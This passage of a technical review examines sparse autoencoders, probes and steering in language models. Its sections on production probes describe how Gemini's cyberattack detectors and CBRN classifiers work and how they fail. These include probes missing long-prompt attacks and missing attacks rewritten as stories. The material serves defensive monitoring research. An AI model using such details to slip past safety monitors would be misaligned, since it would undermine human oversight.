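They argue that only neuron features correspond stably to anything in the MLP. Other latents may too, since slightly over half of those that recurred in the largest dictionary were not neuron features. A transcoder may also give a cleaner version of a neuron. In one layer they examined closely, a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, and neurons respond to more unrelated things when they are weakly active.

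Transcoders were clearly better than neurons at detecting specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the latent and the neuron that detected it best. The passage that activated the latent most strongly contained the phrase 76% of the time, while in most models the passage that activated the neuron most strongly almost never did. None of these results applies directly to SAEs on the residual stream, which has no neurons for a latent to match.

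### What the reconstruction leaves out

Even the fully trained SAE in the comparison with frozen baselines left about 15% of the variance unexplained. The SAEs on small Pythia models that Li (2026) measured in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* left between 6% and 22%. No latent represents this unexplained part, so a list of active latents can look complete while omitting part of the activation. In the artificial data, the missing part included most of the rare features.

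The percentage doesn't measure how much the omission matters, because an SAE's loss weights errors by their size, not by their effect on the network. Suppose later layers multiply one coordinate by 100 and another by 1. An error of 0.1 in either coordinate adds the same amount to the SAE's loss, but the resulting squared errors in the output are 100 and 0.01.

Training on rescaled activations changes the weighting and can change which features the SAE finds. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) generated artificial features and then stretched the space, up to 100 times more in some directions than in others. Undoing the stretching before training raised the average similarity between latents and true features from 0.51 to 0.91. But when they generated the features directly in the stretched space, the same step lowered the similarity from 0.84 to 0.48.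 In a real network, nobody knows in advance which case applies.

### The assumption that tokens are independent

An SAE processes each token's activation separately, and its loss sums the reconstruction errors and sparsity penalties over tokens. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) show in *Priors in Time* that this amounts to assuming that the concepts at one position are independent of those at earlier positions, and that the number of active concepts doesn't tend to grow as a text goes on.

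Neither assumption fits language. In a passage about Harry Potter, most of what is relevant at one word, such as the fact that he is a wizard, is still relevant at the next. In the two models that Lubana and colleagues examined, up to 100 preceding activations could account for up to about 80% of the variance in the current one. The number of dimensions needed to describe the activations also rose steadily with position in the text.

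A fixed limit on active latents can break up a structure that the model represents as a whole. Lubana and colleagues give the example of someone describing their week from Monday to Sunday. If the activations for the days lie along a curve and the SAE can't use enough latents to follow it, the SAE may cover the curve in separate pieces, with different latents for neighbouring points. A list of active latents would then not show how the days relate.

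Under the independence assumption, a "Harry Potter" latent can stay active for a whole paragraph, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so. Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative that first predicts part of each activation from earlier activations and requires only the remainder to be sparse.

### Attribution graphs that depend on small margins

Researchers also use latents to trace a computation through the layers. They build an attribution graph, which estimates how changing each latent at one layer would affect the latents at later layers. They compute these estimates from derivatives, assuming that the set of active latents stays the same.

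A TopK SAE can easily violate that assumption. Suppose it keeps the two highest-scoring latents, sets the rest to 0, and the scores are 5, 4 and 3.9. An intervention at the previous layer lowers the second score to 3.8. The graph predicts that the second latent falls from 4 to 3.8 and the third stays at 0, but the second actually drops to 0 and the third rises to 3.9.

Li tested five public pairs of TopK SAEs on neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Zeroing one latent changed which latents were active at the next layer in 74–89% of cases, and the latents that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change. For the pair Li studied most closely, using derivatives to predict the change gave a median error of 0.739, on a scale where predicting no change gives an error of 1. Applying the derivatives to every latent's score and then selecting the top ones again cut the error to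 0.121.

This correction made the graph better at predicting the SAE's latents. Li wrote the latents predicted with and without the correction back into the language model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The corrected version predicted the change in that preference less accurately, because the latents that switched on and off implied a larger change in the activation than the model had made. Much of the switching may therefore be an effect of the SAE's cutoff. If the second and third latents in the example have similar directions, replacing one with the other hardly changes the activation.

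These results concern models with at most 160 million parameters, and the last one covers a single task. They also depend on the type of SAE. In the one ReLU pair that Li tested, latents that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change, because a ReLU latent's strength rises continuously from zero. Milder interventions also caused less switching, with a 10% reduction in a latent changing the selection in about a fifth to a quarter of cases. An attribution graph is still a reasonable source of guesses about a computation, and a researcher can check any link in it by making the intervention and rerunning the model.

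### Why an imperfect dictionary can still be useful

How much these defects matter depends on what a researcher claims about a latent. If she claims that it is active on legal language, she can test this on new text, whether or not the network represents legal language as a single concept. She can also use the latent to form a hypothesis and then test it without the SAE. The claim that the network computes its answer by combining a particular set of latents needs much more evidence, because absorption, instability between seeds and missing variance could each make it false.

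An incomplete dictionary can still be useful. One that contains only the most common features can describe much of what is active in ordinary text, and the phrase detectors show that training can find specific concepts that single neurons don't isolate. It is much riskier to conclude that the network doesn't represent a concept just because the dictionary has no latent for it.

Anyone who wants to rely on a particular latent can train a second SAE with a different seed to see whether the latent reappears, or compare the SAE's scores with those of frozen baselines. These checks take little compute. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments took about 12 hours to train on a single data-centre GPU.

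## Do sparse autoencoders detect known concepts better than linear probes?

An SAE with missing or unstable latents could still do a practical job well, such as flagging prompts in which a user wants help with a crime. This is a downstream task, meaning one that can be defined and scored without mentioning interpretability, and a linear probe is the obvious baseline. In two studies from early 2025, linear probes on raw activations usually did better than SAEs on such tasks. A later study of personal data found the opposite. In 2026, Google reported that it had put probes into its Gemini models, although simple linear probes failed on one important kind of input.

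### Why a sparse probe might generalise better

An SAE probe is a classifier fitted to the latent strengths that the SAE's encoder computes from each activation. A *k*-sparse probe uses only *k* of the latents, whereas an ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can weight every coordinate of the activation.

Researchers hoped that the SAE probe would cope better than the dense probe with distribution shift. They had little reason to expect it to win on data like its training data, because each latent's strength is a simple function of the activation, so the dense probe starts with at least as much information. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published one of the two studies in March 2025, explain the hope by separating three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn. Noise holds only for the training examples, a spurious correlation holds for all data of the same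 kind but not for other data, and true signal holds everywhere. More training data removes the noise but not the spurious correlations.

Suppose some of the harmless training prompts are questions while all the harmful ones are instructions. A dense probe can improve its training score by scoring questions as slightly less harmful, but it will then score harmful questions too low. A probe limited to five SAE latents is less able to use such incidental features. If the SAE has clean latents for violence, fraud and other harms, training should select those, and the probe should still work on new kinds of prompt.

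### Harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts

Smith and colleagues tested this on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The probes had to detect whether a user wanted something harmful, regardless of whether the model would have refused. The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset.

To make the task harder, the researchers added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts. Jailbreaks are texts meant to get a model past its safety training, for instance by asking it to play a character. They also wrapped some harmful-looking text in harmless instructions, such as a request to count its words. They trained the probes on four jailbreaks and two harmless instructions, then tested them on two new jailbreaks, two new harmless instructions and prompts from other datasets. The data included 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the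 same kinds and 3,850 examples of the new kinds.

The dense probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation sets and just over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes on a single SAE latent did not fit the training data well. With between 5 and 20 latents, SAE probes separated the familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had predicted that the sparse probes would generalise better than the dense probe.

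The SAE probes may have done worse than the dense probe because the SAEs were not trained on real conversations. DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations, but the text was ordinary pretraining data formatted as user prompts, with no replies from the model. Smith and colleagues therefore trained new SAEs on chat data from scratch, and separately trained the existing ones further on it. Each approach closed roughly half the gap between the SAE probes and the dense probe. Adding the harmful-intent prompts to the SAE's training data made no clear difference.

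The researchers also trained dense probes on the SAE's reconstructions to see how much relevant information the SAE had discarded. Compared with probes on the original activations, AUC fell by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The second drop means that the probe scored the harmless prompt above the harmful one in about 48 more of every 1,000 such pairs. Further training on chat data reduced this drop only to 0.039. A small drop on familiar data therefore doesn't show that an SAE has kept the information a detector needs on unfamiliar data.

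### A comparison across 113 datasets

Harmful intent is only one concept, and SAEs may be unusually bad at detecting it. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, ranging from detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence to identifying whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They used the base version of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

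For each task, the SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between positive and negative examples. The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, some nonlinear, trained on the raw activations.

The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had the baselines. For each task, they chose the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data. They did this once with the baselines alone and once with SAE probes added, and called this selection method the "quiver of arrows". Adding SAE probes can lower the recorded AUC. For example, if logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation and an SAE probe scores 0.92, they would choose the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.88 on test data and logistic regression would have scored 0.91, the recorded AUC is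 0.03 lower than it would have been without SAE probes.

With plenty of balanced data, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then tried four conditions in which a dense probe should struggle:

| Condition | What the researchers varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Quiver of arrows |
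| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive examples | Quiver of arrows |
| Label noise | 0% to 50% of training labels flipped | One SAE probe against logistic regression |
| Distribution shift | Eight tasks with altered test prompts | One SAE probe against logistic regression |

In the last two conditions, the validation data no longer resembled the test data, so it couldn't be used to choose a method, and the methods had to be compared directly. SAE probes gave no improvement on average in any of the four conditions, and under distribution shift they often did worse than logistic regression. Across eight SAE designs, probing performance was slightly better with newer designs, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

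The two studies are not fully independent. They share two researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, and their main experiments use SAEs from the same Gemma Scope collection at layer 20 of the same 9-billion-parameter model, in its chat and base versions. But the Llama results also favour linear probes, and Smith and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a separate group, found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

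### How the earlier advantage disappeared

A few months before this study, its two lead researchers, Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels, had published a more favourable account of SAE probes. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they explain that they kept finding promising results for SAEs, but most of the advantage disappeared when they built a stronger baseline.

Part of the problem was that, on some very noisy datasets, the researchers had compared the best test score from each group of methods. Suppose five SAE probes and one baseline all have a true AUC of 0.80, and their measured scores typically vary by about 0.02. The best of the five SAE probes will score about 0.82 on average and appear to beat the baseline. When the researchers chose by validation score instead, they could no longer reliably tell when the SAE probe was the better choice.

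SAE probes also appeared to have an advantage when probes used every token in a prompt, not just the last. In 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes at detecting requests related to biological misuse. They fitted the SAE probes to each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, and the ordinary probes to the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activation.

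Taking the maximum of each raw coordinate across tokens handicaps the baseline, because a single coordinate of the residual stream needn't mean anything on its own. Suppose a concept's strength is the first coordinate minus the second, and a prompt's two tokens have activations (2,0) and (0,2). A latent that reads the concept has a value of 2 at the first token, so its maximum is 2. The maximum of each raw coordinate gives (2,2), and the difference is 0, so the concept is no longer detectable.

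Kantamneni and colleagues built a fairer baseline called an attention probe. It learns one vector that sets each token's weight and another that scores each token for the concept, then takes the weighted average of the scores. On 60 of their datasets, chosen at random, SAE probes that used the whole prompt beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% for SAE probes that used only the last token. When attention probes were added to the baselines, the SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%. The researchers did not have Anthropic's dataset, so they couldn't check whether it was one of the few on which SAE probes really are better.

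### Latents that stop working when the prompt changes

On the "living room" task, one latent had an AUC of 0.99 in English. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. The latent was inactive on the French phrase, and less active on translations into 14 other languages than on the English original. Nothing in its label, "mentions of living rooms", indicated that its activity depended on the language.

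Spurious latents explain less of the failure. For two tasks, including this one, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the eight latents in the probe by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on the other. These gains are much smaller than the drop the shift caused.

A perfect SAE might not have solved Smith and colleagues' problem, because "harmful intent" may not be a combination of a few simple concepts. What counts as harmful depends partly on the people who wrote the labels. A dense probe can match their judgement by adding up thousands of weakly relevant directions, while a sparse probe can use only a handful. The SAE may also lack latents for some of the right concepts, or have equally good latents for misleading ones. Smith and colleagues suspect a mixture of these causes but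 did not separate them, so their result doesn't show how much improving the SAE's training would help.

### What SAEs revealed about the datasets

SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find flaws in their data before the comparison began. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the probes they reported. The dense probe would probably have learned the same shortcuts from the uncorrected data, so its near-perfect score was partly due to the SAE.

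Kantamneni and colleagues had similar successes. In a task of distinguishing human text from ChatGPT's, a single latent reached an AUC of 0.82 but was active mostly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, another latent seemed to respond to bad grammar, and many of the sentences where it conflicted with the label looked ungrammatical. In a sample of 1,000 sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from the label 25% of the time.

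Simpler methods could find these faults too. The researchers ran the ordinary ChatGPT-versus-human probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it scored punctuation highest. Logistic regression also picked out the mislabelled CoLA sentences. But Kantamneni and Engels point out that a dense probe produces a single direction that mixes features, so this check may miss a spurious feature that is only the second or third most important. They also found SAEs considerably easier to use for this, because Neuronpedia already provides labels and examples for the latents.

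One CoLA result favours the SAE. On sentences where the original label was apparently wrong, the single latent agreed with the three models more often than the 128-latent probe did, and both did considerably better than logistic regression. The latent already responds to bad grammar, and wrong labels can't change what it responds to. However, all the methods had about the same accuracy on the corrected test set as a whole, so those that did better on the mislabelled sentences did worse on the rest. Smith and colleagues credit this study with finding an SAE advantage when labels are highly corrupted, but the study's average over all 113 datasets shows no such advantage.

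### Did the studies test the right thing?

Smith and colleagues announced that their team would deprioritise basic SAE research and speculated that the field had invested too much in it. They also based this decision on other groups' negative results on steering and on removing knowledge from models, and on flaws in SAEs such as absorption. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, good applications shouldn't be so hard to find. They still expected SAEs to be helpful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

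Sam Marks, who co-developed the truth probes described earlier, thinks probing is the wrong evidence for part of this conclusion. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, he wouldn't expect a sparse probe on its latents to generalise much better than a dense one. He thinks the experiments test a claim about classifiers rather than SAEs, namely that classifiers generalise better when they depend on few concepts. He also argues that if a dense probe is used only as a classifier, and nobody examines its direction, its better performance counts against interpretability in general, not just against SAEs.

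Nanda replied that detecting harmful intent is useful whatever the theory behind it. He would have accepted SAE probes that came close to the dense probe, but took the size of the gap as a sign that the SAEs had not found the right concepts. The gap is a fair reason not to use SAE probes as detectors, but it is weaker evidence that the SAEs missed the right concepts, because it would also appear if the model had no single concept of harmful intent to find.

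A reader's comment on Kantamneni and Engels's post makes a related argument that even an ideal SAE could lose to the baselines. The study used one layer for every task, but the model may represent some concepts more clearly at another. At a layer where a concept is less clear, a baseline can combine many weak clues in a way that a sparse probe can't. The reply was that this could favour the baselines in principle but probably made little difference. The objection applies less to the DeepMind study, whose researchers chose the layer for the one concept they were testing.

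Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the latents. In the earlier example, a classifier uses gender to guess professions. If no labelled data separates the two, a researcher can still read the latents' labels and switch off the ones related to gender, whereas a researcher using an ordinary probe would need labelled examples of gender. Marks and others had reported success on this task, but deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, and he accepts that the task was easier than he had thought. Another participant in the discussion doubted that the situation is common, since anyone willing to put effort into interpretability could usually collect better data instead.

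A commenter on the DeepMind post suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead of a human label. If the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the labellers', a latent that represents the model's concept might predict refusals well but score badly on the labels. The DeepMind experiment can't distinguish such a latent from a poor one.

### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented win for SAE probes comes from *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire. Rakuten, a Japanese technology group, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of messages to its AI agents. The probes had to train on invented messages, to protect customers' privacy, and work on real ones in both English and Japanese.

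Goodfire's detector for personal data runs each message through Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model run alongside the main one, and classifies every token. SAE probes found a larger share of the personal data in real messages than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes. Their performance also dropped much less between invented and real messages, and they generally did better when some of the training labels were wrong. In tests by language, though, they had no advantage on English alone.

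Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from the earlier ones. The shift from invented to real data may be larger than the shifts in those studies. Its SAE had only 8 latents for each coordinate of the activation, which may have reduced unhelpful splitting. The task was to label single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of the text was in a language that Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support. The classifier may also matter, because Goodfire's best SAE probe was a random forest, which makes decisions by comparing one input at a time with a cut-off. That suits latents better than raw coordinates, for the same reason that taking maximums does. The choice of classifier can't explain the whole result, though, because attention probes don't have this weakness and still did worse.

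The strongest baseline was DeBERTa, a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned for the task. It matched the SAE probe at marking the exact boundaries of each item and beat it when partial overlap was enough. Goodfire's argument for the SAE probe is that more detectors can be added to the same activations at almost no extra cost. Goodfire also says the probe costs between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much to run as prompted language models with comparable accuracy, but this would apply to ordinary probes too.

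Rakuten deployed the SAE probes, so at least one company has found them good enough for real use. But this evidence comes from a single task and was reported by the company that built the detector. The published notes to *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, an interview with two Goodfire staff, even list personal data among the tasks on which SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations.

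### Probes in production

After their comparison, Smith and colleagues predicted that linear probes could monitor the most capable models using little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used probes to monitor for requests to help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes now running in Gemini. The paper's main comparison shows where the plain linear probe fails, but it doesn't show whether SAE probes are better because it doesn't include any.

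Long prompts are difficult for linear probes to classify. A standard probe for whole prompts averages its scores for every token. If 10 tokens of an attack score 20 and the other 990 tokens in the prompt score −1, the average is about −0.8, and a probe with its cut-off at zero misses the attack. Using the highest score instead avoids this but makes false alarms much more likely, because a single harmless token can cause one. If one harmless token in 100,000 crosses the cut-off, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine that do.

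Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise design that passes each activation through a small neural network, computes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens, and returns the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can then trigger the probe, but a single odd token is less likely to. Except where noted in the table, they trained the probes only on short prompts. They tested them on prompts that included long ones padded with code.

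| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error over all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| Chosen ten-token-window probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
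| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. Training on long prompts also fixes the attention probe, but cost 22 times as much. In Kramár and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have lower errors than any probe, although they write at one point that one of their probes outperforms every language model they tried. The probes' advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models.

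Combining a probe with a language model works better than using either alone. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than sending all of them, though the error bars are wide. The detectors are still seriously vulnerable to deliberate attempts to fool them. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the chosen probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

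*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports more favourable results for linear probes that detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probes, which read many layers at once, were about as robust to a fixed set of jailbreaks as language models fine-tuned for the same task, though a fixed set is an easier test than attackers who adapt. Reading all the layers of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, which is negligible compared with the computation needed to run the model itself.

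### New combinations of known concepts

Linear probes that score near-perfectly on one kind of distribution shift can still fail on another. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines cases where familiar concepts appear in new combinations. A linear probe can still isolate one concept if the network has at least as many dimensions as concepts and each concept has an independent direction, but it can fail in superposition, where the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

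Suppose three concepts have the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (−0.8,−0.6). A difference-in-means probe for the first concept is trained on activations that contain the first and second concepts, which add up to (1,1), and activations that contain the second and third, which add up to (−0.8,0.4). The probe's direction is the difference, (1.8,0.6), and its midpoint is (0.1,0.7). If the first and third concepts then occur together, a combination that wasn't in the training data, the activation is (0.2,−0.6). Subtracting the midpoint leaves (0.1,−1.3), whose dot product with the probe's direction is 0.18 − 0.78 = −0.6, so the probe wrongly classifies the first concept as absent.

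Someone who knew the three directions could find the active concepts by searching for a combination that adds up to (0.2,−0.6). If at most two concepts are active and no strength is negative, the only such combination is the first and third directions, each at strength 1. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* recommends running this kind of search for each activation instead of using a linear probe or the SAE's one-step encoder. In a language model, though, the search depends on a learned dictionary that contains the right directions, and an SAE's dictionary is most likely to lack the directions for rare concepts.

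## Can these methods change a model's behaviour as intended?

In 2024, Anthropic researchers amplified one SAE latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, which made the model mention the Golden Gate Bridge in its responses. Editing activations to change behaviour like this is called steering. If steering worked for any concept, developers could adjust a model without retraining it, and they would have a good way to test whether a latent's label is accurate. But in the main comparisons so far, asking for the concept in the prompt has worked better than steering. Researchers disagree mainly about how SAEs compare with other ways of editing activations.

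### Adding a direction to an activation

The usual method adds a multiple of one vector to the activation at a chosen layer, at every token, while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

The vector *v* can be a probe's direction, a difference in means, the decoder direction of an SAE latent or, for a lens, a direction that raises the score of a chosen token.

Some researchers instead clamp an SAE latent, setting it to a fixed strength *a*. If its current strength is *z*, they add (*a* − *z*) times its direction. Clamping to 10 therefore adds 8 times the direction if the latent is at 2, and 10 times if it is off. The J-lens coordinate swaps described earlier exchange the amounts of two concepts rather than adding one.

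The edit has to be strong enough to change the text but not so strong that the text becomes incoherent, and the range between the two can be narrow. Bhalla and colleagues used the logit lens to steer Gemma 2 2B towards "yoga". With an edit 0.6 times as long as the activation, the model generated text about planning a holiday in Costa Rica and looking forward to the yoga retreats. With an edit of 0.7, it generated text that gave "Yoga, Yoga, Yoga" as a favourite song and then just repeated the word.

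### Lenses, SAEs and probes in one framework

That example comes from a 2024 study by Bhalla and colleagues, which compared lenses and SAEs directly. They treated each method as an encoder, which turns an activation into readable features, and a decoder, which turns edited features back into an activation. An SAE already has both. The logit lens has no decoder, so they used the pseudoinverse of the unembedding as one. Tokens far outnumber an activation's coordinates, so usually no activation gives exactly the edited scores, and the pseudoinverse finds one whose scores come close. They did the same for the tuned lens, including its learned matrix. For probes and difference-in-means vectors, they added the vector to the activation.

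The experiment tested GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on 210 open-ended prompts, such as the start of a sentence about a favourite museum. The ten target concepts were all words or names, including "coffee", "chess" and "San Francisco". An edit counted as successful if the target word or name appeared in the next 30 tokens. A language model rated the coherence of the text, and its ratings agreed well with human ratings.

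The two lenses generally succeeded most often for an edit of a given size. The logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time and the tuned lens about 60% while keeping coherence within one point of the unedited text's average. SAEs, probes and difference-in-means vectors needed much larger edits, and prompting worked better than all of these methods.

This test favours lenses, because a lens edit directly raises the score of the word that counts as a success. A latent that made the model write about espresso without mentioning "coffee" would fail. SAEs were also at a disadvantage because Bhalla and colleagues replaced the whole activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction, so every edit included the reconstruction error. On GPT-2 Small, the error vector was 1.64 times as long as the activation. Clamping avoids this error, because it changes only the part of the activation along the latent's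 direction.

Inaccurate labels were another problem for SAEs. A latent labelled as references to coffee sometimes turned out to represent beans and coffee beans, so steering with it only sometimes made the model mention coffee. The probes steered poorly even though they classified every training and test example correctly. Bhalla and colleagues attributed this to spurious correlations in the training data.

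On three broader concepts (religion, gendered language and writing in French), prompting was again generally best, and no other method did consistently well across models and concepts. The logit lens needed ten hand-picked tokens for religion and ten for gender, and the researchers couldn't use it for French. SAE edits often led to repetition or nonsense, such as "did you know that the piano is actually a Christian Muslim?"

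The SAE edits were nearly perpendicular to the lens edits for the same concept, even when both succeeded. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs, probes and difference-in-means vectors tend to represent what the text has already mentioned, while the lenses represent what the model is about to say. If so, "the coffee direction" could refer to at least two different directions, and only the lens direction would be a direct way to make the model say "coffee".

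### AxBench

The most widely discussed comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores methods on detecting concepts and on steering towards them. It tested 500 concepts at each of two layers per model, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts were the labels of SAE latents on Neuronpedia, so each had a latent that supposedly matched it.

For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 responses that included it, and the researchers paired them with 72 that didn't. They trained the supervised methods on these 144 examples, at a cost of less than a cent per concept. The detection test also included harder negative examples, which used a related word in a different sense.

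For steering, each method had to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*C*), for staying relevant to the instruction (*I*) and for fluency (*F*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

The overall score is zero if any of the three scores is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) gives examples from a later run of the benchmark. A model steered towards alcohol correctly translated "good evening" as "Bonsoir", then warned about excessive drinking. Its three scores were 2, 2 and 1, for an overall score of 1.5. A model steered towards China was asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, and described Beijing. It scored 0 overall because it ignored the instruction.

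Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best on five instructions and measured the score on five others. The table shows averages over the two models and four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a small set of added weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
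| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the 144 examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 is the researchers' own method. It learns a single direction that must both detect the concept and, when added to the activations, make responses that contain it more likely. It also did better than the lenses in Bhalla and colleagues' test on Gemma 2 2B, the only model for which they had ReFT-r1.

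The detection results repeat the pattern from the previous section, but they depend heavily on how the researcher picks the latent. Using labelled examples to pick it, instead of relying on the latent's own label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. So a large part of the SAEs' poor detection score came from bad latent labels rather than a lack of useful latents. The test was also fairly easy, since a classifier that only counted the words in the text, without using the model's activations, reached 0.914.

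Choosing latents with examples improved detection but not steering, where these latents scored slightly worse than those chosen by label. Difference in means steered better than the latent chosen by label on 59% of concepts, a modest advantage, and both methods were far behind prompting. Wu and colleagues accept that the labels partly explain the SAEs' weak results, because they tend to describe specific tokens instead of broader ideas. The SAEs for the 2B model also came from its base version, because nobody had released any for the chat version.

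Clamping the latent did worse than adding its direction, scoring about half as much (0.088 on average). Whatever the steering method, stronger edits made the answers less relevant to the instruction.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

In AxBench, the linear probe had almost the best detection score but the worst steering score in the table. The two scores can differ this much because errors in a direction matter much more when a researcher adds the direction to an activation than when she only uses it to read the activation.

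Suppose the model represents a concept along (1,0), but a method has learned (0.8,0.6). In ordinary text, the first coordinate varies between 0 and 4 depending on the concept, while the second is always about 0.1. The dot product with the learned direction is 0.8 times the first coordinate plus about 0.06. It ranks every activation correctly, so the mistake doesn't affect the AUC.

Now suppose the researcher wants to raise the concept by 4. She adds 5 × (0.8,0.6) = (4,3), which also moves the second coordinate from 0.1 to 3.1. The later layers have never received such a value, so its effect on the output is unpredictable. If she instead tries to remove the concept by removing the learned direction from the activation (4,0.1), about (1.4,−1.9) remains. A third of the concept is still there, and the second coordinate is again far outside its usual range.

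A detector's errors also affect only its score, while an edit changes the input to every later layer. Each token the model generates under the edit then becomes part of the input for the next token. This may be one reason excessive steering so often ends in repetition.

Adding a vector found by logistic regression, like (1,−1) for "cat", can change concepts other than the intended one, because logistic regression corrects for interference between features. Difference in means doesn't correct for interference in this way, which could explain its higher steering score, although AxBench doesn't test this explanation.

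### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench used the wrong latents. A latent's label describes the text that activates it, but steering depends on how the latent affects the text the model then generates. The paper measures these two properties separately, starting from the 20 tokens that the logit lens ranks highest for the latent's decoder direction.

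The **input score** is the fraction of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among these 20. For the **output score**, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and greatly amplify the latent. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and calculate

(1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

The output score is the increase in this value over the unedited model. A high score means the latent makes the model produce the words that the lens associates with it.

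One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 had an input score of 0.82 for "primary" and an output score close to zero. Moderate steering didn't make the model say "primary", and strong steering made it repeat "school". The latent seems to represent that the last word was "primary", so amplifying it makes the model continue as if it had just written that word. A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for "hair", and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Few latents scored highly on both measures. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network, and high output scores of the last third.

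Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with a high enough output score:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, repeated, all latents | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, repeated, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, from AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, from AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
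| Prompting, from AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement that makes SAEs competitive with supervised methods. But part of the improvement came before they removed any latents. At layer 31, repeating the experiment raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387, three quarters of the total gain. They used different instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and didn't rerun the other methods under the same conditions. Compared with their own unfiltered results, selecting latents multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31.

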